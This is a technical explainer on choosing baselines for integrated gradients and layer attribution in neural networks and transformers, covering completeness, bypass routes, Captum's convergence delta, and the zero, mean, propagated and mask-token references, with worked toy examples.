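Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the total is the effect of ablating every neuron in the layer at once, but that this doesn't hold for a subset of the neurons. With the mean baseline (2, 0), the two neurons had scores of 0.5 and 2.5. Setting only neuron 1 to its reference value lowers the output by 1, from 3 to 2, and setting only neuron 2 to its reference value lowers it by 3. Setting both lowers it by 3, which is the sum of the scores but not of the separate drops.

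If every layer uses the baseline propagated from the same x′, the attributions total F(x) − F(x′) at each layer that carries all of the input's influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues make this point about conductance and connect it to the older principle of layerwise conservation, under which no evidence is lost between layers. Zero and mean baselines lack this property. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends using integrated gradients to score connections between neighbouring layers, notes that a layer's average activation often differs from what the layer computes when given the previous layer's average. The two layers' baselines then correspond to different model outputs, so their totals differ.

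### Routes around the layer

The formula for the total assumes that F(x) = g(h(x)), so the output depends on the input only through the chosen layer. The proof for conductance makes the same assumption implicitly. Dhamdhere and colleagues expand the derivative of F with respect to an input feature into a sum over the layer's neurons, and conclude that completeness holds for any single hidden layer. The expansion is correct for a plain stack of layers. If a connection skips the layer, the derivative has another term that the sum omits.

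Completeness is guaranteed only if the layer is a cut, meaning a set of activations that every route from input to output passes through. Without a cut, completeness can fail. For example, suppose neuron 1 of the toy model, m = 1 + 2t, is multiplied by a quantity s = 1 + t that bypasses the layer. As t goes from 0 to 1, m goes from 1 to 3 and s from 1 to 2, so the output s·m goes from 1 to 6, a difference of 5.

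Suppose we attribute to m alone. Layer integrated gradients keeps s at its actual value of 2 while m moves, so m gets 2 · (3 − 1) = 4. Conductance lets s move with the input, so m gets

∫₀¹ (1 + t) · 2 dt = 3

Neither score is 5, because neither includes what s contributed.

| What the method scores | Credit of m | Credit of s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| m alone, s fixed at 2 | 4 | none | 4 |
| s alone, m fixed at 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
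| m by conductance | 3 | none | 3 |
| m and s together | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Together, m and s form a cut, and only the last row accounts for the whole difference. The two separate runs add up to 7, which is too much because each run attributes the full benefit of the other variable's increase to its own variable.

The score of 4 is still a correct answer to a narrower question. If m falls back to 1 and everything else stays the same, the output drops from 6 to 2. The missing 1 is what s would have added with m at its reference value, (2 − 1) · 1. Writing G(m, s) for the output and using primes for baseline values, the full difference splits into

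F(x) − F(x′) = [G(m, s) − G(m′, s)] + [G(m′, s) − G(m′, s′)]

and layer integrated gradients on m returns only the first bracket.

### Where to cut a transformer

In a transformer, the residual stream between two blocks is a cut if it includes every token position. An MLP layer's output, its neurons, and the attention output are not cuts, because the residual stream also carries the input past them. The scores for any one of these sum to the effect of replacing that component while the stream around it stays the same.

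The bypass in a transformer is additive, whereas the toy example uses multiplication. If the output were s + m, both methods would credit m with 2 of the total difference of 3, and the bypass would account for the other 1. The methods can disagree in a real model because the later layers are nonlinear and make the two quantities interact.

Integrated gradients can score an MLP output and keep completeness if it is applied to the sum r + m at every position, where r is the residual vector that bypasses the MLP and m is the MLP's output. Together, these sums form a cut. Each coordinate's attribution is its difference from the baseline times an average gradient, so it splits exactly into a part for r and a part for m. Since the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, r can be split further in the same way. An early layer then gets credit only for what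 it added to the stream directly, while anything later layers compute from its output is credited to those layers.

Attributing to the whole grid of activations and then summing the row for one token position gives that token's share of a complete total. Running the method on that row alone gives a different quantity, because the other positions can still affect the output through attention. Separate runs for each row therefore need not add up to the change in output, just as interpolating the two toy neurons one at a time did not. After the last attention layer, however, the next-token logits depend only on the final position's residual vector, so that vector is a cut by itself.

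Attributions to neurons pooled from several layers need not sum to the change in output. Some routes from input to output bypass all of these neurons, such as those that run only through attention and the residual stream, so the sum omits their effect. Other routes pass through several of the neurons in turn, so the same change in output is counted more than once.

Two successive cuts illustrate the second problem. In the two-neuron model, the product z₁z₂ is a one-unit layer above the two neurons. With propagated baselines, the neurons' scores sum to 2 and the product's score is 2. Adding them gives 4, although the output changed by only 2, because both layers account for the same difference at different stages of the computation.

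Dhamdhere and colleagues pooled 5,484 filters from nine successive layers of their image network and found that 5 to 10 of them could account for a typical classification. Each layer's conductances sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the pool's conductances sum to nine times that. Dividing a filter's conductance by its own layer's total gives its share of the change in output. Dividing by the pool's total understates that share ninefold but doesn't affect how the filters rank. In a pool of transformer neurons, the two problems shift the sum in opposite directions, so it could match the change in output by accident.

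### What Captum computes

For layer integrated gradients, Captum picks points on the straight line between the layer's activations for the baseline input and those for the actual input, 50 by default. For each point, it runs the model on the actual input, replaces the layer's activations with that point, and computes the gradient of the output with respect to them. Any value that bypasses the layer therefore stays as it is on the actual input. In the bypass example, s stays at 2, so m gets an attribution of 4.

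Captum can also report a convergence delta. To calculate it, Captum runs the whole model on both inputs and takes

delta = Σⱼ Aⱼ − (F(x) − F(x′))

In the baseline run, s falls to 1, so the delta is 4 − 5 = −1. With s fixed at 2, the output is linear in m and its gradient is the same at every point on the line, so the delta is −1 for any number of steps.

The documentation describes the delta as an approximation error. Captum's *Layer Attribution* reference page adds that it may serve as a proxy for correctness, and the library's introduction, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, suggests using more steps if the delta is large. More steps help when the layer is a cut, but not with the bypass. Captum's conductance function uses the same test. It varies the input itself, so s changes too, and the reported delta approaches 3 − 5 = −2 as the number of steps grows.

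Users can create a bypass without noticing. Many language models take both the text and an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions hold real tokens. If the user passes the mask as one of the inputs, Captum gives it a baseline too, which is all zeros by default. The gradients then come from runs with the actual mask, but F(x′) comes from a run with the baseline mask. Even the embedding layer is then not a cut, because the mask goes around it. Passing the mask as an additional argument avoids the problem, since Captum leaves additional arguments unchanged in every run.

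Captum's default baseline, an input of zeros, is also easy to misread. A language model's input is a list of token IDs, the numbers of the tokens in its vocabulary, so a zero input is token 0 at every position. Token 0 is padding in BERT and T5, the start-of-text marker in RoBERTa, and the unknown token in Llama 2. In GPT-2 and Llama 3 it is the exclamation mark, so the default reference for a ten-token prompt is the activations that ten exclamation marks produce.

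To use zero activations or an average as the baseline, it is simpler to treat the upper network as the model and apply ordinary integrated gradients to it. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the baseline must have the same shape as the input, which here is the layer's activation, so any b of that shape works. The delta is then the difference between the sum of the scores and the correct total, g(h(x)) − g(b). In the bypass example, with s passed along as a constant 2, the score of m is still 4, but the delta becomes 4 − (6 − 2) = 0 because the total it is compared with has changed.

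### Telling integration error from a missing route

How the delta changes as integration points are added is more informative than its size. At the input of the two-neuron model, it shrank from −0.41 with 20 points to −0.08 with 100, as an integration error should. If it levels off at a nonzero value, the scores probably leave out a route through the network.

A single small delta is not enough, because the two errors can cancel. Suppose the output is s·m² instead of s·m. It goes from 1 to 18, a difference of 17, while the exact score of m with s fixed at 2 is 18 − 2 = 16. Now approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at the end of each step, which is one of Captum's options:

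| Steps | Score of m | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 1 |
| 8 | 17 | 0 |
| 80 | 16.1 | −0.9 |
| 800 | 16.01 | −0.99 |

With eight steps, the delta is perfect but the score is off by 1. Adding steps makes the score more accurate but the delta worse.

One more forward pass separates the two errors. Run the model on the actual input with the layer overwritten by b, and call the output P. Then

delta = [Σⱼ Aⱼ − (F(x) − P)] + [F(x′) − P]

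The first bracket is the integration error, which goes to zero as the number of steps increases. The second comes from the missing route and doesn't depend on the number of steps. In the last example, P is 2 and F(x′) is 1, so the second bracket is −1. With eight steps the first bracket is +1, so the two cancel, which explains the zero.

Even the second bracket can be zero when there is a bypass. If m in the s·m example starts from 0 instead of 1, so that m = 3t, the output goes from 0 to 6. With s fixed at 2, m receives an attribution of 2 · 3 = 6, so the delta is zero. But s also contributed, since attributing to both together gives 4.5 to m and 1.5 to s. The check does not detect this contribution because s has no effect on the output while m is 0.

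Swapping the input and the baseline shows that this layer is not a cut. For a cut, the swapped run follows the same line backwards, so the exact scores keep their size and change sign. Here, the swapped run fixes s at 1 and gives m a score of −3 instead of −6, and the delta becomes +3. Even with these tests, the only sure way to know whether a layer is a cut is to look at the architecture.

### Whether attributions should add up

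In a comment on the Apollo Research post, one reader doubted that completeness is worth having, but stressed that this view was tentative. The reader saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or the mean, and thought no sensible method could provide completeness. The reader also applied this objection to attribution in general, including dividing up credit for a decision.

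The respondent asked whether this scepticism also applied to Shapley values. They defended completeness, also tentatively, as a way to keep attributions properly normalised, arguing that scores without some bound hardly deserve to be called attributions.

Normalisation is useful when each attribution is read as part of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive, and consider it clearly desirable when people use the network's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums from credit data. An insurer who wants to explain a premium item by item needs the items to add up to it. Similarly, a researcher who wants to report what percentage of a logit difference comes from each token position needs the attributions to add up to that difference.

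But completeness is a weak bound on individual scores, because it fixes only their sum, and large positive and negative scores can cancel. Conductance gave 10/3 and −4/3 for a change of 2, and completeness would equally allow 1,000 and −998. Completeness is also easy to obtain by rescaling. The hybrid scores of 10/3 and 0 become complete if we multiply both by 3/5, but we learn nothing new about either neuron. Completeness is more useful when a method should satisfy it without rescaling, because a wrong total can then reveal a mistake in the computation.

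The sceptic's case is strongest when units interact. Setting either toy neuron to zero removes the entire output of 3, so scores that sum to 3 must understate the effect of at least one neuron. That is a drawback for someone who wants to predict the effect of an ablation. Uniqueness theorems don't settle the matter. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of axioms and show that only integrated gradients satisfies each set, but a reader who rejects an axiom in a set can reject the conclusion drawn from that set.

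The same commenter asked whether integrated gradients is simply slower than ablation. For one connection it is, since ablation needs only a single forward pass. For all the connections between two layers of d units, according to the replies, ablation takes d² forward passes, while integrated gradients takes d times the number of steps, with a forward and a backward pass at each step. With 768 units and 50 steps, that is 589,824 passes against 38,400 pairs of passes. The count for ablation is right if the aim is to measure how each connection affects the final loss. If the aim is only to see how one layer's units affect the next layer's, ablating each unit once and recording the whole next layer takes 768 passes, far fewer than integrated gradients needs. In either case, speed has no bearing on whether the scores add up.

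Apollo Research acknowledge that they give up completeness when they move from one input to a dataset. To measure how strongly two units interact across many inputs, they take the root mean square of the scores, which stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. With a good choice of coordinates, though, they found no case in which this gave zero to an obviously important unit.

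## Activations produced by a baseline input

With a propagated baseline, b = h(x′), the attributions account for the difference between the output on x and the output on the baseline input x′. If x is "The keys on the cabinet" and x′ is "The key on the cabinet", that difference is the effect of the plural. With a row of padding tokens as x′, it is the effect of having any words in the input.

The idea comes from DeepLIFT. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run one reference input through the network to get a reference value for every neuron. To choose that input, they suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use an all-zero image, since zero is the background. For DNA they got sensible results by setting every position to the background frequencies of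 the four letters, although no real sequence looks like that.

Another way to choose x′ is by the model's output on it. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) studies models that read a query and a document together and judge whether the document is relevant. It requires a baseline input on which the model gives "relevant" and "not relevant" equal probability. If F is the difference between the two logits, F(x′) is 0 and the attributions sum to F(x). If F is the probability of "relevant", they sum to F(x) − ½.

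A counterfactual prompt is chosen to favor a different output, so it is not a neutral baseline. Suppose the logit of "are" is 3 higher than that of "is" after "The keys on the cabinet" and 3 lower after "The key on the cabinet". With the second prompt as the baseline, the attributions sum to 6. This is the right total for explaining the switch from one verb to the other, but it is twice the logit difference on the first prompt alone.

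### From an input to a hidden reference

A baseline input with zeroed word embeddings can still produce nonzero activations in the hidden layers. BERT adds a position vector to each word embedding, and its layers have bias terms, so zeroing the word embeddings leaves a different hidden vector at each position. Llama models have no bias terms and encode position only by rotating vectors inside attention. If every embedding is zero in such a model, every later activation is also zero, and the propagated baseline is the same as the zero baseline.

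Tokens that frame the text cause a subtler problem. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* kept RoBERTa's start, separator and padding tokens in the baseline and replaced only the words, so that the framing tokens would get no credit. This works at the input, but by the first hidden layer, attention has moved information from the words into the start token's vector, which now differs between the input and baseline runs and can receive credit. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, describe the same difficulty in vision transformers, where the corresponding token accumulates contributions from the image patches and its credit is hard to divide among them.

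Padding is an awkward baseline because the attention mask normally hides it from the other tokens. If x′ replaces the words with padding but keeps the original text's mask, the model attends to tokens that were masked during training. The resulting reference can also depend on text length. In the RoBERTa experiments, the output on the padding baseline peaked for short texts and settled at a high value for long ones. The output on a baseline of mask tokens stayed nearly constant, though the zero baseline gave a lower output at almost every length.

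These differences hardly affected the quality of the attributions. The researchers removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and measured how the output changed. On four text datasets, the four baselines did about equally well, though the mask token was consistently slightly worse than the others. The researchers compared only attributions to the embeddings, so the reference activations that these baselines produce at hidden layers might differ more in quality.

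When the baseline input is a counterfactual prompt, the baseline activations are all ones that the model computes for ordinary text. The main requirement is that the two prompts align token by token. They need the same number of tokens because the formula subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. If a replacement name takes two tokens where the original took one, every later word is compared with its neighbour. In a left-to-right model, the activations before the first changed word are identical in both runs, so those positions get zero attribution.

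### A mask token as a learned absence

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs argued for the mask token as a baseline in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model. During training, a random process replaces between 0 and 100% of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. Guide Labs concludes that the mask embedding becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position".

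An autoregressive model, which learns to predict each token from the ones before it, normally has no input that it was trained to treat as missing information. According to Guide Labs, such a model never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding that way. It extrapolates when given these unfamiliar inputs, and attributions measured from them depend on that extrapolation. But Guide Labs also credits Madsen and colleagues with introducing masking during fine-tuning, so an existing model can probably be trained later to treat a masked input as missing information.

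How well this argument works depends on how much masking the model was trained on. RoBERTa was also trained on masked text, but with only about 15% of the tokens missing, so a sentence made entirely of mask tokens is unlike its training inputs. That may be one reason the mask baseline did worst in the RoBERTa experiments. Even for Steerling-8B, a long prompt with every token masked is unusual. Training draws a separate masking rate for each block of text, uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance that ten blocks in a row all have rates above 90% is one in ten billion.

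Guide Labs also describe the line from the mask embedding to the actual embedding as a path of states the model was trained on, but training includes only the two endpoints. The points between them are blends of the mask embedding and a word's embedding.

Steerling-8B's developers use the mask baseline for the input embeddings. Running the masked text through the lower layers would give a hidden reference, but the vector at a masked position would then represent a prediction of the missing word rather than its absence, because the model is trained to predict masked words. In "The capital of France is Paris", masking the last word probably produces late activations close to those for "Paris" itself. Measured from that reference, the position gets credit only for what the model could not predict from the rest of the sentence. Masking every word removes the context, so the activations roughly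 reflect the model's predictions about text in general.

### Why layers should agree on the total

All of this concerns which input to run. The main argument for running one at all, instead of choosing a reference directly in the hidden layer, comes from looking at more than one layer. Let f be the computation that takes layer l to layer l + 1, let b_l and b_{l+1} be the two references, and let g_l and g_{l+1} be the parts of the model above each layer. The argument then goes as follows:

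1. Both layers are cuts, so the attributions at each one divide up a complete change in the output.
2. The two sets of attributions should describe the same change, so their totals should be equal.
3. By completeness, the totals are F(x) − g_l(b_l) and F(x) − g_{l+1}(b_{l+1}). They are equal only if the model gives the same output from both references.
4. This should hold for any quantity computed from layer l + 1, and not just by luck for one logit.
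5. Therefore b_{l+1} = f(b_l): the reference at each layer must be the image of the reference below it.

The step from 4 to 5 becomes clear if we attribute a single unit i of layer l + 1 to the layer below. Those attributions sum to fᵢ(z_l) − fᵢ(b_l), where z_l is the actual activation at layer l and b_l is the baseline. To compute attributions for layer l + 1 itself, the formula multiplies the average gradient with respect to unit i by the unit's actual value, fᵢ(z_l), minus its reference value. The two changes match only if the reference value is fᵢ(b_l). The same reasoning applies to every unit in the layer.

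Repeating the argument for each earlier layer, down to the embeddings, gives the propagated baseline. DeepLIFT's totals agree across layers by design, because its scores sum to the same difference in output for any set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute the output. Cui and Fan likewise use a version of integrated gradients that sets the baseline for the whole model at the input.

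Averages break the agreement wherever a layer is nonlinear. Suppose a unit has the value −1 on one input and 3 on another, a ReLU follows, and the output is whatever the ReLU returns. The mean baseline is 1 before the ReLU. After it, the two values are 0 and 3, so the mean baseline is 1.5. For the input on which the unit is 3:

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 1 | 1.5 |
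| Output from that baseline | 1 | 1.5 |
| Actual output | 3 | 3 |
| Total attribution | 2 | 1.5 |

Each stage has only one unit, and the ReLU passes a value of 3 through unchanged, yet the unit's credit falls by 0.5 between the two stages. This drop is the difference between the average of the ReLU's outputs and the ReLU of the average. It is zero only when all the values lie on the same side of zero.

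A ReLU maps 0 to 0, but some layers do not. A sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, maps 0 to 0.5. If the unit's actual value is 3, the sigmoid returns about 0.95, so the attributions total 0.45 with a zero baseline before the sigmoid and 0.95 with one after it. A bias term can also make the total depend on where the zero baseline is placed. The total is the same at every layer when the layers are linear and have no biases, as in a toy transformer that Cui and Fan built from three attention layers. They multiplied each layer's attention map, with the residual connection folded in, by its gradient. The products summed to 0.0955 at every layer, which was also the model's output.

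Premise 2 is the most questionable. A researcher who studies a single layer never compares totals between layers, so a mismatch does no harm. The mismatch matters when someone traces attributions across layers, or reports that a token accounts for 40% of the output at one layer and 60% at another, because those percentages refer to different changes in the output.

The conclusion also covers only how to pass a reference upwards, not which reference to start from. In the ReLU example, passing the mean of 1 through the ReLU gives a reference of 1 afterwards as well, and the total is 2 at both stages. The argument therefore permits a mean or zero baseline at the lowest layer under study, provided that the baselines at higher layers are computed by passing it through the network. It gives no particular support to using a real piece of text. Nor does it provide a way to derive a lower layer's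 baseline from a higher one, because an average chosen at the tenth layer usually corresponds to no activation at the ninth.

### Inherited and zero references inside BERT

In *LIG* (June 2026), Suzuki, Hino and Murata ran a related experiment inside the layers of BERT-base, using 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. They used two methods to score how much each token going into a layer contributed to each token coming out. The whole-layer score treats the layer as one step. The composed score uses two steps, first crediting the input tokens for each attention head's output, then crediting each head for the layer's final output, after the MLP. The two credits are multiplied and summed over the 12 heads for each pair of tokens. If the baselines are consistent with each other, the composed scores should be close to the whole-layer ones.

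Integrated gradients explains a single number, but these outputs are vectors. Suzuki and colleagues therefore explain how far the output vector has moved from its baseline value:

‖u(α) − u(0)‖₂

Here u(α) is the output at position α on the path, and the bars denote L2 distance. The distance is zero at the start, so by completeness the scores sum to the distance at the end. Dividing the scores by that distance gives shares that sum to 1. The gap between the two methods is the L2 distance between their lists of shares, averaged over sentences, layers and output tokens.

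Their preferred attention baseline depends on the output token. To explain token j, the baseline replaces every input token's vector with j's, so the path starts from identical vectors. Attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which at this baseline equals j's value vector regardless of the weights. The scores therefore measure what the other tokens add to j. Token j's vector does not change along the path, so its score is zero. Some configurations replace this zero with an estimate from the zero-baseline scores or the attention weights.

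For the second step, the MLP needs a reference for the head outputs. It can inherit the vectors that attention produced at the start of its path, which applies the rule b_{l+1} = f(b_l) within a layer, or it can use zeros. These are the smallest gaps for each whole-layer baseline:

| Whole-layer baseline | Attention baseline | Gap, MLP from zeros | Gap, MLP inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Self-token, with estimate for j | 0.769 | 0.770 |
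| Self-token | Self-token | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Self-token, with estimate for j | Self-token, with estimate for j | 0.784 | 0.784 |

The distances can be compared only within a row. The whole-layer baseline determines both the shares that the composed scores have to match and the scale of the distances, so 0.214 in one row and 0.769 in another do not show that the self-token baseline is better.

The residual stream probably explains much of the difference between those rows. The composed calculation holds the part of token j's vector that bypasses attention at its actual value. The whole-layer calculation does the same with a self-token baseline, because token j starts at its actual value. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer calculation scales that part up from zero, so token j receives attribution that the composed score cannot include.

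Inheriting the reference made almost no difference. Changing the MLP reference moved the gap by about 0.001 at most, while changing the attention reference moved it more. In the first row, using zeros for attention as well raised the gap from 0.769 to 0.777. In the second row, adding the estimate for j raised it from 0.214 to 0.239. Suzuki and colleagues list only the three best combinations for each whole-layer baseline, so a poor attention baseline may worsen the result by more than these differences.

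The tie is only weak evidence against the argument about totals. In the second row, the inherited reference makes the composed and whole-layer paths start from the same output, and zeros do not, but the experiment could hardly have detected a resulting disagreement in totals because it rescales every total to 1. The totals of 2 and 1.5 in the ReLU example would both have become 1. The MLP reference can also only change how much weight each of the 12 heads gets, which matters little if the heads distribute credit over the tokens in similar ways. And the experiment never passes a reference from one layer to the next, because each layer starts from its own self-token baseline. The experiment does suggest that zeros are an adequate MLP reference when only the tokens' shares within one layer of BERT matter.

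### Combining layers in CA-LIG

Consistent baselines matter more for methods that merge attributions from all layers. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose one such method, context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients (CA-LIG). It applies layer integrated gradients at every transformer block, sums each token's row of attributions to get one score per token, and combines the results with information from attention.

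Mersha and Kalita do not make clear which reference they use at each layer. They describe it as a "neutral reference point" in the method and give no formula. In the experimental section, they mention a straight line from a zero embedding baseline to the input embedding. That would specify the reference at the embeddings, but at higher layers it could mean either zeros or the activations that zero embeddings produce. In BERT, one of the models they tested, these are different vectors and generally give different attribution totals. They planned to release their code once a journal accepted the paper, which would show which reference they used.

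The token scores at one layer satisfy completeness for any reference, because adding up each row preserves the total. CA-LIG loses completeness when it combines the layers. It first normalises the token scores within each layer, so scores of 2 and 1 become indistinguishable from scores of 200 and 100. This removes the size of the change in output, and no later step restores it. CA-LIG then multiplies the normalised scores by the gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, normalises each row, and multiplies the matrices of all the blocks together. The introduction calls the final maps "relevance-conserving", but a comparison table in the appendix claims only approximate conservation across layers.

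Two details of the published formulas also matter for implementation. The coefficient λ is meant to balance the attention gradients against the token scores, but the experiments set it to 1, which removes the separate token-score term and leaves only the product of the two signals. The formula also multiplies the matrices from the first block to the last. In the method that CA-LIG builds on, as Cui and Fan write it, the last block comes first, which is correct when rows represent receiving tokens and columns represent sending tokens. The two orders generally give different scores.

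The design can still rank tokens or image patches well. When Mersha and Kalita restored an image's patches in order of their CA-LIG scores, the model's average confidence in its original prediction was 0.617, compared with 0.473 for ordinary integrated gradients. When they deleted patches in that order, it was 0.215, compared with 0.346, where lower is better. A relevance propagation method that also uses attention gradients came much closer, with 0.567 and 0.237, so the attention gradients may account for much of the gain. These tests did not vary the hidden reference or require the scores to add up to a particular total.

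### An arbitrary input and impossible states

A critic can accept the argument about totals and still object that the scores depend on an input somebody picked. Requiring a particular output at x′ does not remove the problem. In the two-neuron model, the output is 1 at t = 0, and it is 1 again at t ≈ 1.15. The second baseline input gives hidden activations of about (3.30, 0.30) instead of (1, 1). For the same actual input, layer integrated gradients then gives:

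| Baseline input | Credit of neuron 1 | Credit of neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| t ≈ 1.15 | −0.20 | 2.20 | 2 |

Both baselines are real inputs, both are consistent across layers, and they disagree about which neuron was responsible.

One reply is that the two rows explain different comparisons. Neuron 1 accounts for the difference between the actual input and t = 0, while neuron 2 accounts for most of the difference between the actual input and t = 1.15. This reply is convincing when the researcher has a particular comparison in mind, such as singular versus plural, but less so for padding or a black image, where the baseline isn't meant to represent anything in particular and is chosen for convenience. Shrikumar and colleagues already conceded in the DeepLIFT paper that the choice of reference is critical and that using several may sometimes be best.

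The other objection is that the straight line can pass through activations that no input produces, like (2, 1) in the two-neuron model. *LIG* lists this among its limitations, and the RoBERTa study quotes a similar complaint about word embeddings, that points on the line are "not representative of text data". In a hidden layer, such points can create credit out of nothing. Take two neurons that are never active together:

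h(t) = (4 · ReLU(2t − 1), 4 · ReLU(1 − 2t))

At t = 0 the activations are (0, 4), at t = ½ they are (0, 0), and at t = 1 they are (4, 0). Let the upper network multiply the two neurons, as before. At least one neuron is always zero, so the output is 0 for every input. But the straight line from (0, 4) to (4, 0) passes through (2, 2), where the product is 4. Each neuron has an average gradient of 2 along this line, so layer integrated gradients gives them scores of +8 and −8. These scores sum to zero, as completeness requires, but they result from an interaction between the neurons that no input produces.

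Conductance assigns zero to both neurons here because the curve through (0, 0) never activates them together. For layer integrated gradients, using a counterfactual prompt as the baseline usually shortens the line, but even a short line can pass through activations that the model never produces.

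## Zero activations as the reference

Setting every hidden value to 0 removes the need to choose a baseline input. The reference is the same for every prompt, and the distance that each unit covers is simply its own activation:

Aⱼ = zⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ( αz ) dα

The path scales the activation vector up from zero without changing its direction. In the two-neuron model, z is (3, 1) and the path is (3α, α). Each neuron's gradient is the other neuron's value, so the average gradient is ½ for neuron 1 and 3/2 for neuron 2. The scores are 3 · ½ = 1.5 and 1 · 3/2 = 1.5. They sum to the full output of 3 because g(0, 0) is 0.

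With a zero baseline, integrated gradients always splits the credit equally between two neurons that the network multiplies together. Activations of 300 and 0.01 would get 1.5 each, just as 3 and 1 do. A neuron whose activation is 0 gets no credit, even if its inactivity affects the output. For example, a neuron might be active for singular subjects and stay at 0 for plural ones. Its inactivity may help the model choose "are", but it can get credit for that only if its reference value is nonzero.

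### Where zero means "off"

Zero is most justified as a baseline for an MLP neuron's activation after a ReLU. The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed vector of weights and adds the result to the residual stream, so a neuron at 0 adds nothing. ReLU returns exactly 0 for every negative input, so neurons are often in this state, and it is fair to call it "off".

Most current transformers use smoother activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU. Their minimums are about −0.17 and −0.28, so 0 is no longer the lowest value, though a neuron at 0 still adds nothing to the layer's output. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is a SiLU output multiplied by a number that can have either sign, so it can be strongly negative. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that zero is an unprincipled reference for neurons in general, because a neuron's default value may not be 0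 and a difference in sign may mean nothing.

The same paper accepts zero for the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + d + e(x)

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, d is a constant vector and e(x) is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises active features, so most of them are 0 at any given token. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, between 54 and 108 of the 32,768 features were active on average, depending on the layer.

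Setting all the features to 0 leaves x at d + e(x) rather than 0, or at d if the error is also set to 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes a feature as active when it helps move x away from its mean, which would make d roughly the mean activation. d can't be exactly the mean, since the mean also includes the features' average contribution. Still, setting all the features to 0 may be closer to using a mean baseline than a vector of zeros.

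If the attention output at a position is zero, the layer adds nothing to the residual stream there. An attention head can't easily output zero because its attention weights always sum to 1. It returns a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which is near zero only if those vectors are small or cancel. Many heads seem to produce a near-zero output by attending to the first token, which affects how much credit that token gets.

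The state that a zero attention output represents depends partly on where the model's biases are placed. GPT-2 adds a bias to every value vector, and because the attention weights sum to 1, this adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends. A researcher can move that vector's contribution into the layer's output bias without changing what the model computes. A zero baseline for the head's output then keeps this contribution instead of removing it.

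In the residual stream, a zero vector means no token, no position and no contribution from any earlier layer, and real text produces nothing like it. Its main advantage as a baseline is that it can make the model's output zero. Llama models have no bias terms, so zeros at every position give a logit of 0 to every token in the vocabulary. The attributions then sum to the logit itself, which is what Sundararajan and colleagues wanted from a baseline. GPT-2 has biases, which generally produce nonzero logits even from a zero stream.

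### The output when no input produces zero

When no input leads to a zero layer, g(0) still exists, but it is an extrapolation. The total splits into two parts:

F(x) − g(0) = [F(x) − F(x′)] + [F(x′) − g(0)]

In the two-neuron model this is 3 = 2 + 1. The 2 is the difference between two outputs the model actually gives. The 1 is the difference between the output at t = 0 and the output from a hidden state that the lower network never produces. Layer integrated gradients divides the full 3 between the neurons, including this 1.

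Zero activations can still be an informative reference. Zeroing all the neurons of one MLP layer in Llama is the same as deleting the layer, so g(0) is the model's output without it. This comparison is useful to someone who plans to remove parts of a model. There is less agreement for other purposes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers replace a component with zeros, add noise to it or use other values, with no consensus on which is best.

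Arora and colleagues use zero as the reference when they have no counterfactual prompt to supply one, which they expect to be the usual case outside template sentences. They rank neurons by scores measured from zero, but evaluate the resulting circuits mainly by setting everything else to its mean activation, because zeros may push the model into states unlike those it was trained on. They report that MLP neurons still give sparse circuits in this test. Zero-based scores can therefore find useful neurons, but ablating to the mean can't confirm the sizes of those scores.

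### Moving the zero

There is a simple way to test whether a reference depends on how someone happened to write the network down. Subtract (1, 1) from the activations of the two-neuron model, and let the upper network add it back:

h̃(t) = (2t, 4t(1 − t))

g̃(u) = (u₁ + 1)(u₂ + 1)

The output is the same as before for every t. At t = 1 the activations are (2, 0) instead of (3, 1). From a zero baseline, neuron 1 moves from 0 to 2 with a constant gradient of 1, and neuron 2 stays at 0. The scores change from (1.5, 1.5) to (2, 0), and their total falls from 3 to 2.

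| Reference | Original activations | Scores | Shifted activations | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mean | (2, 0) | (0.5, 2.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, 2.5) |

The propagated and mean baselines give the same scores after the shift because they move with the activations. Suppose the shift subtracts a vector c. Running x′ through the new lower network gives h(x′) − c, and averaging the new activations gives the old average minus c. Each reference moves by the same amount as the actual activation, so the differences between them and the gradients along the line stay the same. The zero baseline stays at 0, which corresponds to c in the original network. Since c can be any vector, rewriting the network this way can make the zero baseline equivalent to any reference.

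Rescaling, by contrast, does not change the scores under any of the three references. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves an activation of 0 at 0.

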